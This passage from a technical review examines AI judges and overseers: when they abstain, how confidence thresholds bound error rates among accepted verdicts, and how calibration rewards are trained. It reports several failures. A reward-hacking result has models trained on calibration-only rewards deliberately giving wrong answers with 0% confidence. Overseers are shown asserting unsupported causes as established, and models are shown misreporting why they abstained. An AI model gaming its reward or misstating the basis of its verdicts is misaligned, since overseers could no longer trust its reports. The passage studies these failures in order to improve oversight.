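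In the fresh-context test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised about two thirds of the conflicts they had overridden. Haoran Xu found a similar pattern without asking a separate question about the conflict. Each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with that list in view. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side, its list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true in 23 of 33 such cases for Claude Sonnet 5.

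Listing the evidence first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges, but GPT-5.6 Terra improved partly by using "conflicting" more often in general. It gave 17 fewer unjustified one-sided verdicts but also 11 more false "conflicting" labels. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without a measurable increase in false labels.

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, and there are good reasons to doubt those labels. Two reviewers relabeled 20 of the claims under a written rubric and agreed on 10. One marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap. A separate reading found that 9 of the 20 did not make clear what would make them true, often because they gave no date or relied on a word such as "unfair". Haoran Xu therefore does not claim that people have confirmed the rates. Even the mask claim's label is debatable, since many readers would accept "refutes"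 with a caveat. The judges' own lists are better evidence because they don't depend only on the label, though a judge may reasonably list a point and then decide that it matters little.

Another problem with the "insufficient" column is that a model without evidence may answer from memory, and its answer is often right, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out. Such a verdict breaks the instruction to judge by the evidence but isn't necessarily false.

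In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), the overseer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, investigated accidents and other failures by gathering evidence piece by piece. It named the official cause in 84% of cases, but it also declared a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined. In 91% of its answers, it presented as established something that the evidence only suggested.

### Does more capability or reasoning help?

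The broadest evidence concerns models that answer questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is not stated. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. In the Llama 3.1 family, increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average abstention performance.

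Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Abstention fell by 24% on average in two reasoning models compared with the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often expressed doubt or invented the missing fact in their reasoning, then gave a definite answer. This resembles the judges that listed evidence on both sides and then chose one. Training probably contributes to the problem by rewarding correct answers and giving no credit for admitting ignorance. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

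These models are now old, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports the same pattern in the GPT 5.4 family. The models received 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. Model size made little difference to how often they abstained, and more reasoning made them abstain less. Across six frontier models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. The second case is closer to what a judge faces when the evidence allows two verdicts, because nothing is visibly missing.

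### When the prompt causes the abstention

So far the problem has been too little abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can also abstain because the prompt gives them an extra option. The study used logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third choice, three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

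Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the abstained questions again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the abstentions were largely a bias, since the models could often answer. But the models scored 79% on all the questions, so the abstentions did pick out harder ones. The extra option reduced the share of questions answered to 65%, and the reported averages imply that it cut the error rate among the answers given from about 21% to 9%. If an error is five times as bad as a referral, it is correct to abstain on questions with a 66% chance of success.

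The models' explanations were a bigger problem than the abstentions. When Ling and colleagues asked whether a model had abstained because of its own inability or because the question was unanswerable, it gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time, even though all of the questions were answerable. An overseer that made this error would report insufficient evidence when it lacked the ability to judge the case, and its operator would look for more documents instead of a better judge.

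The effect was small on ordinary questions with four options, and it weakened as instruction-tuned Gemma models grew larger. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the right answer. A judge that marks work correct or incorrect is closer to the true-or-false format, so adding a "cannot tell" label might affect it in the same way. This doesn't always happen, since Gemini 3 Flash never used its "Abstain" label.

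### Missing information that does not matter

A judge can also be wrong to abstain when information is missing, because the missing information may not affect the verdict. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical scoring systems. The CHADS₂ score estimates stroke risk in people with a heart rhythm disorder. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A score of two or more means high risk.

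A patient with a previous stroke is at high risk even if the notes mention nothing else. A patient with high blood pressure and no information on the other items could score anything from 1 to 6, so the notes don't settle the matter. In general, let $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest scores that fit the notes, and $T$ the threshold. The case is undecidable if

$$S_{\min} < T \le S_{\max},$$

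and decidable otherwise. Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly, so ignorance of the rules could not account for its errors. The table gives the share of correct responses on cases with missing information, for a plain prompt and for a cautious one. The cautious prompt told models to reason step by step and answer only if highly confident, and warned that the user would go to prison if they made mistakes.

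| Model | Decidable, plain | Decidable, cautious | Undecidable, plain | Undecidable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

With complete information, every model scored at least 93%. With missing information, the models sometimes abstained needlessly but more often gave unjustified verdicts. In 102 of the 125 errors in the step-by-step condition without the warning, the model filled a gap with a plausible value, usually by treating an unmentioned condition as absent. Asking the models to check their own responses did not help, since accuracy on undecidable cases was no better even among the responses they endorsed.

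Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing one kind of error inevitably increases the other. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.45, across models and prompts, between accuracy on decidable cases and accuracy on undecidable ones. But the results for individual models don't show that the tradeoff is inevitable. With the cautious prompt, six of the eight models improved on undecidable cases and did at least as well as before on decidable ones. Only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 gained accuracy on one kind of case and lost it on the other. The benchmark has just 94 cases, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5.2's rise from 11% to 57% is large.

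The models in this study made clinical decisions and did not oversee another system, but the task is close to grading with a rubric, where a judge has to work out whether an item it can't check could change the final grade. None of the three prompts told the models to calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. That instruction would be worth trying, since a comparison rule helped Xin Xu's monitors so much.

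### An "incomplete" label in use

Some evaluations already let judges report that the evidence is insufficient. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI systems attempt 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Four models then reviewed every attempt without a reference solution. In each review, the model labeled the attempt solved, partial or unsolved. If it reported too little evidence to decide, the review counted as "incomplete".

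Only 8 of the 2,296 reviews were incomplete. Five were GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and three were Qwen3.8-Max's reviews of its own attempts. The reviewers still disagreed about which problems the systems had solved. They credited GPT-6 Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions, and on seven of its attempts only some reviewers said "solved". At least one reviewer must have been wrong about each of these attempts, yet none marked those reviews incomplete. No experts checked the verdicts, so nobody knows which reviewers were wrong.

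Reviewers may have used the label so rarely partly because of how it was defined. It covers insufficient evidence, but a finished proof usually contains everything a sufficiently good mathematician needs to judge it. A reviewer that couldn't follow the proof could only call the attempt solved, partial or unsolved.

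## How can a confidence threshold limit the errors among accepted verdicts?

Judges seldom decline cases on their own, but an operator can decline for them by accepting only verdicts whose confidence is above a threshold. Researchers call this selective evaluation. If the operator uses labeled cases to choose the threshold, statistical methods can limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. This works even for a weak or badly calibrated judge, but its coverage, the share of verdicts accepted, will be low. The limit applies to the average over similar cases, so any particular verdict may still be wrong.

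### From labeled cases to a threshold

The operator first collects cases like those the judge will handle and gets the correct verdicts from people or another trusted source. The judge then gives a verdict and a confidence score on each case. For each possible threshold, the operator counts how many verdicts score at or above it and how many of those are wrong. The operator picks the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate reliably below the target, and from then on treats any verdict with a lower score as an abstention. The score doesn't have to be a true probability, so Judge C's inflated scores would work as well here as Judge B's.

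The observed error rate is not reliable by itself, because a small sample can contain unusually few errors by chance. Judge B got 3 of its 60 high-confidence verdicts wrong, or 5%. A judge with a true error rate of 10% would make three or fewer errors in about one in seven samples of 60.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, allows for this luck. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ accepted verdicts are wrong. The bound is the highest true error rate $R$ at which a result this good would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

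$$R^{+} = \max\Bigl\{R : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^{i}(1-R)^{n-i} \ge \delta\Bigr\}.$$

If $\delta$ is 5%, the bound is at or above the true error rate in at least 95% of the samples an operator might draw. The simplest case is a sample with no errors. The sum then reduces to $(1-R)^n$, so the bound is $1-\delta^{1/n}$. For 59 accepted verdicts,

$$1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 0.0495.$$

If 59 accepted verdicts contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. With 58, the upper bound is 5.03%. One error raises the number of verdicts needed to 93, two errors to 124 and three to 153. Judge B made 3 errors in 60 verdicts, so we can conclude only that its error rate is below 12.4%.

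These counts refer to accepted verdicts. A judge that accepts 30% of cases needs about 200 labeled cases to produce 59 of them.

### Trying several thresholds

The bound is valid for a single threshold that the operator fixed in advance. Operators want to try several and keep the one with the highest coverage, but each extra try adds another chance that a threshold passes wrongly. If 20 thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing wrongly, at least one would do so 64% of the time. The real risk is smaller because thresholds overlap (every verdict above 90% is also above 80%), but it can still be well above 5%.

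One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The operator lists the thresholds in advance from strictest to most lenient, tests them in that order at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The search can end on a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The first threshold on the list has to accept enough labeled cases to be able to pass, which means at least 22 verdicts for a 10% target at 90% confidence.

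### A cascade of judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed-sequence testing to judges that pick the better of two responses. The labels are people's preferences, so an error here is a disagreement with the annotators.

They got their confidence scores from "simulated annotators". The prompt shows the judge five choices by one annotator and asks it to predict that annotator's choice on a new pair. The researchers repeat this with examples from $N$ annotators, usually five, and average the probabilities. If $T_j$ is the set of examples from annotator $j$, the confidence is

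$$c(x) = \max_{y}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, T_j).$$

On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 0.217 with the plain token probability to 0.095, and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of the gain didn't depend on imitating real people, because when Jung and colleagues gave the example choices random labels, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705.

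The judges work as a cascade. Mistral 7B evaluates each pair first, and if its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo is also below its threshold, the system abstains. The researchers calibrate each judge on the labeled cases where the earlier judges fell below their thresholds, and each test uses $\delta/3$ instead of $\delta$ because there are three judges. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the target unless at least one of them does, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

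Jung and colleagues repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data, using 392 or 500 labeled cases for calibration. They set $\delta$ to 10%, so at least 90% of the runs should meet the target.

| Benchmark | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Accepted verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
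| Auto-J (chatbot replies) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

When GPT-4, the cascade's strongest judge, worked alone and without abstaining, it agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, a lower rate than the cascade reached. When the researchers set GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate alone, without the statistical bound, coverage was similar at 60.9%, but only 54.4% of runs met the target.

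With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as the baseline of asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one annotator, it cost about a third less than that baseline, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

Some abstentions reflected disagreement among people. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority's answer on the pairs that the cascade accepted, compared with 82% on the pairs it declined. A stronger judge would not remove that disagreement. These judges are now old, so the coverage figures are best read as a 2024 baseline.

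### Learning a better confidence score

Fixed-sequence testing reaches the highest coverage when errors become steadily more common as confidence falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that confidence scores from simulated annotators do not always follow this pattern. With Llama 3 8B as the judge on Chatbot Arena, raising the confidence threshold sometimes lowered the judge's agreement with people.

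They trained a small neural network to produce the confidence score instead. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example choices. It learns from pairs of cases in which the judge agreed with people on one and disagreed on the other, and it should score the agreement higher by at least a margin $\gamma$. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on how often it will misorder new pairs, which is roughly

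$$\text{new pairs misordered} \le \text{training pairs not separated by } \gamma + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\Phi}{m}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of training pairs and $\Phi$ grows with the size of the network and its weights. A wide margin shrinks the last term but is harder to achieve on the training pairs, so the training procedure adjusts $\gamma$ as it goes.

Jin and colleagues then tested both scores in two cascades with a target of 85% agreement. One cascade ran from Llama 3 8B through Qwen2.5 72B to GPT-OSS-120B, and the other from Mistral 7B through Llama 3 70B to GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the share of runs that met the target. This share should again be at least 90%.

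| Dataset | Llama–Qwen, simulated | Llama–Qwen, learned | Mistral–Llama, simulated | Mistral–Llama, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The learned score helped everywhere and usually had slightly higher coverage, but it needed about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset. Both scores reached 90% in only two of the eight comparisons.

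Poor ordering, which Jin and colleagues blame for the misses, can't fully explain them. It makes a fixed-sequence search stop too early, which reduces coverage but doesn't make the search more likely to pass a bad threshold. Some runs may have missed by chance because the researchers measured success on a finite test set, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 37%. An operator would be wise to check the chosen threshold on fresh labeled cases before relying on it.

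### Judging each pair in both orders

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler score and a less demanding rule for the threshold. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers average its two probabilities for response A, as described earlier. They turn the average $\bar p$ into an entropy:

$$s = -\bigl[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\bigr].$$

The entropy is 0 when the judge is certain and about 0.69 when it is evenly split. An average confidence of 95% gives an entropy of 0.20. An average of 65%, as in the earlier example, gives 0.65, and the judge would probably have to abstain. Entropy only rescales the averaged confidence, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

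The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that treat a new case as one more draw from the same source as the labeled cases. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate, and suppose that $k$ of the $m$ labeled verdicts accepted at some threshold are wrong. SCOPE picks the most lenient threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{m} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the judge is wrong on the new case. For a 5% target, 20 accepted verdicts without an error are enough, compared with 59 under Clopper–Pearson, but the guarantee is weaker. Clopper–Pearson limits how often an unlucky sample leads to a bad threshold, while SCOPE aims only to keep the error rate within the target on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For example, a judge with a true error rate of 10% would still get 20 verdicts in a row right 12% of the time.

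Even the guarantee about the average can fail. The proof treats the new case and the labeled cases as interchangeable, but the threshold depends only on the labeled ones. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. In 28% of samples of labeled cases, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right, and a rule with a 10% error target will then accept some new verdicts. On average, 12% of those will be wrong wherever the threshold lies, which is above the target.

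This gap made no visible difference in the experiments, which used 1,000 labeled pairs for calibration and averaged results over 1,000 splits. With a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. In the table, "errors" means the error rate of the same judge when it judged each pair in only one order and never abstained.

| Judge | MT-Bench errors | MT-Bench coverage | RewardBench errors | RewardBench coverage | Chatbot Arena errors | Chatbot Arena coverage |
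|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 59.4% | 24.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 15.0% | 89.2% | 22.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 12.0% | 98.3% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 13.4% | 93.5% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

Coverage was highest where the judge's error rate was already close to the target. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5 32B had to decline only 1.7% of pairs, partly because averaging the two orders had corrected some of its verdicts. Stricter targets greatly reduced coverage. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, coverage was 1.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B.

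Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a threshold set by the observed error rate. The gain came from SCOPE's score rather than its conformal rule. The simpler method used probabilities from a single order, and on the same scores SCOPE's rule is stricter, so it could never accept more verdicts. SCOPE's score requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with many commercial models.

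### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge that lacks a fact may be able to look it up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that does this when grading answers to factual questions without a reference answer. The judge first gives a verdict from memory. If its confidence is too low, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt, and the judge tries again. If its confidence in the new verdict doesn't clear a separate threshold, the system abstains.

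In one case, a model answered that Steve Carell voices a surfer in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Qwen3-14B, judging from memory, accepted this as a "well-documented fact", but rejected it after seeing search results that named Johnny Depp. Such a mistake is checked again only if the judge's confidence falls below the threshold for verdicts from memory. Searching can also make a judge less certain, as it did for Qwen3-8B on 14% to 29% of cases, depending on the dataset. The threshold for search-based verdicts is meant to catch these cases.

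The table gives coverage when Qwen3-8B is the judge and the target error rate is 20%. The judge graded answers from another copy of itself and from the stronger Llama 3.1 70B.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B's answers, memory only | Qwen3-8B's answers, with search | Llama 70B's answers, memory only | Llama 70B's answers, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
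| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

Searching raised the judge's accuracy on Natural Questions from 54% to 79%, so it almost met the 20% error target without declining anything. This helps explain why coverage rose from 7% to 82%. On Llama's answers, the judge's accuracy with search was only 71%, and it had to decline about half of them. A stronger model's mistakes may be more plausible and harder to refute from three short search results. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, showed the opposite pattern on Natural Questions, with coverage of 14% on Qwen3-8B's answers and 32% on Llama's. The 82% coverage falls to 24% with a 15% error target and to 2% with a 10% target.

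Some of the higher coverage may come from the change of prompt rather than the search results. In one comparison, Badshah and colleagues gave the judge the search prompt with the results left blank. On HotpotQA, this alone raised coverage from 5% to 57%, and adding the results raised it to 74%. They overlook this result when they write that the methods without retrieval reached at most 7%. The comparison covered only HotpotQA and TriviaQA, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain on Natural Questions came from the change of prompt.

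### What the threshold search costs

Badshah and colleagues prove that the Clopper–Pearson bound remains valid with two thresholds, provided the operator fixes both in advance. The theorem does not cover their own method, which tries every pair of thresholds the data allow, up to a million with 1,000 labeled cases, and keeps the pair with the highest coverage.

They also tested a variant that divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs tried, which restores the guarantee. With a million pairs and a 5% error target, the number of error-free verdicts needed rises from 59 to 328. At the 20% target, the correction reduced coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. On the easier datasets, coverage stayed at 93% for TriviaQA and 100% for PopQA.

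Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too strict, because neighboring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same cases. They also note that the uncorrected method kept the error rate within its target in every configuration they tested. The first argument is sound, but the second is weaker because the reported error rates are averages over 100 splits, while the guarantee concerns how often the error rate on a single split exceeds the target. In the Natural Questions example, the average was 18%. Error rates typically varied by one or two points between splits, so some splits may have exceeded 20%.

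An operator could avoid most of this penalty by choosing the thresholds on half of the labeled cases and computing the bound once on the other half. This fixes the thresholds before the test, as the theorem requires. If the judge accepted 82% of 500 test cases, or 410, it would meet the 20% target with up to 68 errors, an observed error rate of about 17%.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose an operator has shown, at 95% confidence, that at most 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong. This limit applies to the average over cases like the labeled ones, and it may not hold when the cases change. Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of case. If 92% of the accepted verdicts concern ordinary questions and are wrong 1% of the time, the other 8% could concern advanced proofs and be wrong half the time, and the overall error rate would still be 4.9%. An operator who needs a limit for proofs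 has to label enough of them to calibrate a separate threshold.

"Wrong" also means only that a verdict differs from its label. In *Trust or Escalate*, a target of 85% means 85% agreement with annotators, who may share a preference for longer or more confident replies. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a small language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference. When Badshah and colleagues kept the same judge and answers but counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the reference exactly, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions fell from 81% to 11% at the same 20% target.

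Labels can also share the judge's mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash predict which of two versions of a web page had won a real test with customers. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, is developing such a judge as a product. The labels came from a consultancy's case library, and 44% of them were based on tests without a statistically significant result. The judge agreed slightly more with the full set of labels than with the reliable ones alone, possibly because it shared the consultants' beliefs about what should win. If so, a threshold calibrated on these labels would partly limit disagreement with those beliefs rather than actual errors. In a small check on new tests, the judge's 33 unanimous predictions were right 76% of the time, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 94%.

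All these methods need someone who can supply correct verdicts for a sample of cases. If no available expert can judge the work, an operator has nothing to count errors against and cannot set a threshold this way.

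## How can a model be trained to report what it cannot judge?

Training can teach a judge to abstain unprompted or to state more accurate probabilities, whereas a confidence threshold can only use the confidence the judge already has. The usual way is to change the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. Researchers have shown that this works, but mostly with models that answer questions rather than judge other systems' work. The method also requires someone to know which answers are right, which is hardest in the cases a judge can't decide.

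### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers score models. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

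Reinforcement learning often uses the same scoring. The model attempts a question several times, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. If only correct answers receive a reward, training reinforces the occasional lucky guess and never an abstention. This fits the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models abstained less after being trained to reason at length.

Developers train judges this way too. *JURIST* (2026) describes a judge that compares two candidate programs and is rewarded for selecting the correct one. In one version of the training, a malformed output counts the same as a wrong selection, so a judge that wrote "I can't tell" would presumably do no better than one that guessed wrong. Learned reward models can add to the problem. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that they often scored an attempted answer above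 an abstention, even when the supplied text didn't contain enough information to answer.

Announcing a penalty in the prompt does little to undo this training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with a stated penalty of up to 100 points for each wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Detailed instructions about when to abstain worked better in the fact-checking and clinical studies described earlier.

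### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that training gives a judge 1 point for a right verdict, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong verdict. If a verdict has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda.$$

Abstaining earns 0, so giving a verdict pays only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$ the threshold is 80%, as in the earlier example of penalties for errors and referrals, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is 90%. Training only has to make the judge abstain more often on the kinds of case where its guesses lose points on average, so the judge doesn't have to calculate $p$.

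A judge with two possible verdicts needs a larger penalty than a model that answers open questions. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so even a small penalty makes guessing score worse than abstaining. But if a judge's chance of being right with one verdict is $p$, its chance with the other is $1-p$, so the better guess is right at least half the time. When $\lambda$ is 1 or less, the threshold is at most 50% and abstaining never scores higher than the better guess, so the penalty must exceed 1. On Xin Xu's undecidable data leaks, a guess would score $(1-\lambda)/2$ on average, which is 0 at $\lambda = 1$ and −1.5 at $\lambda = 4$. With $k$ possible verdicts, the best guess is right at least $1/k$ of the time, and $\lambda$ must exceed $1/(k-1)$.

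Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in a benchmark's instructions. If the threshold is $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is the same rule solved for $\lambda$. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They argue that one model can then do well at every level of caution, whereas an unstated threshold forces developers to guess how cautious the model should be.

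### Rewarding an accurate probability

An abstention hides the difference between a verdict with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 79% chance. A reward for stated probabilities can preserve it. Let $p$ be the true chance that a verdict is right and $q$ the probability the judge states. The average Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the penalty is smallest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not a proper score. Its average is $p + (1-2p)q$, which is smallest at $q = 1$ whenever $p$ is above 50%, so a judge that was right 60% of the time would minimize its penalty by claiming to be certain. The logarithmic score is proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. For a wrong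 verdict at 99% confidence, the penalty is about 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers a question, writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and states a probability. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its average are

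$$R = c - (q-c)^2, \qquad \text{average } R = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best report is again $q = p$. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The small model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each required two paragraphs of evidence, with one or both paragraphs removed from two thirds of the questions. It was also trained separately on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with training for correctness alone, and with a second model that read the first model's solutions and predicted whether they were right.

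| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.37, the same as its error rate, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% for almost every answer. RLCR reduced the score to 0.21. Stating 62.1% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence in general. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to recognise some of its errors.

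The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis.

The second model is more relevant to overseers because, like a judge, it reads another model's solution and estimates whether that solution is right. On mathematics, it distinguished right solutions from wrong ones better than the RLCR model did with its own solutions.

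### When calibration makes answers worse

The Brier penalty is zero for a model that gives an absurd answer and states 0% confidence. A model that earns rewards only for calibration can therefore do very well by answering everything wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that this happens in practice, and that a correctness reward prevents it only if the calibration term isn't too large. If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, a calibrated answer earns on average

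$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

At $k = 2$ this equals $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by giving one whenever its best answer is probably wrong. For any $k$ up to 1, the most likely answer is the best choice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with some evidence removed.

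| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative loss was greatest on hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some of the deliberate errors were answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The effect also depended on the data. With a weight of 2, accuracy barely changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to almost zero on another.

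A judge has less opportunity to exploit such a reward. When it chooses between two verdicts, the better one has at least an even chance of being right, so $p(2p-1)$ is never negative. Under the logarithmic reward, giving up earns more reward when the chance of being right is below about 65%, so a judge could still gain by writing something other than a verdict on its closest cases. A judge that only rates somebody else's finished work can't make its task easier by being wrong, because its rating doesn't change whether the work is correct.

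Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In most of their tests, the trained models became less or more confident, as intended. An operator who fears false approvals more than unnecessary referrals could use the first kind to make a judge err towards doubt. On one set of mathematics problems, however, the reward with the heaviest penalty for overconfidence reduced accuracy on the easy questions from 53% to 33%.

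### Training a judge to rate solutions

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of training a judge to be calibrated. Its "explanatory verifier", a version of Qwen3-8B, reads a problem and two attempted solutions, writes out its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 to 10. Because it rates them separately, it can rate both as wrong, which a judge that must pick the better solution can't do.

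The reward first converts a rating $v$ to a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, then applies the logarithmic score. With $y = 1$ for a correct solution and $y = 0$ for an incorrect one, each solution contributes

$$y\ln\hat p + (1-y)\ln(1-\hat p), \qquad \hat p = 0.1 + 0.08\,v.$$

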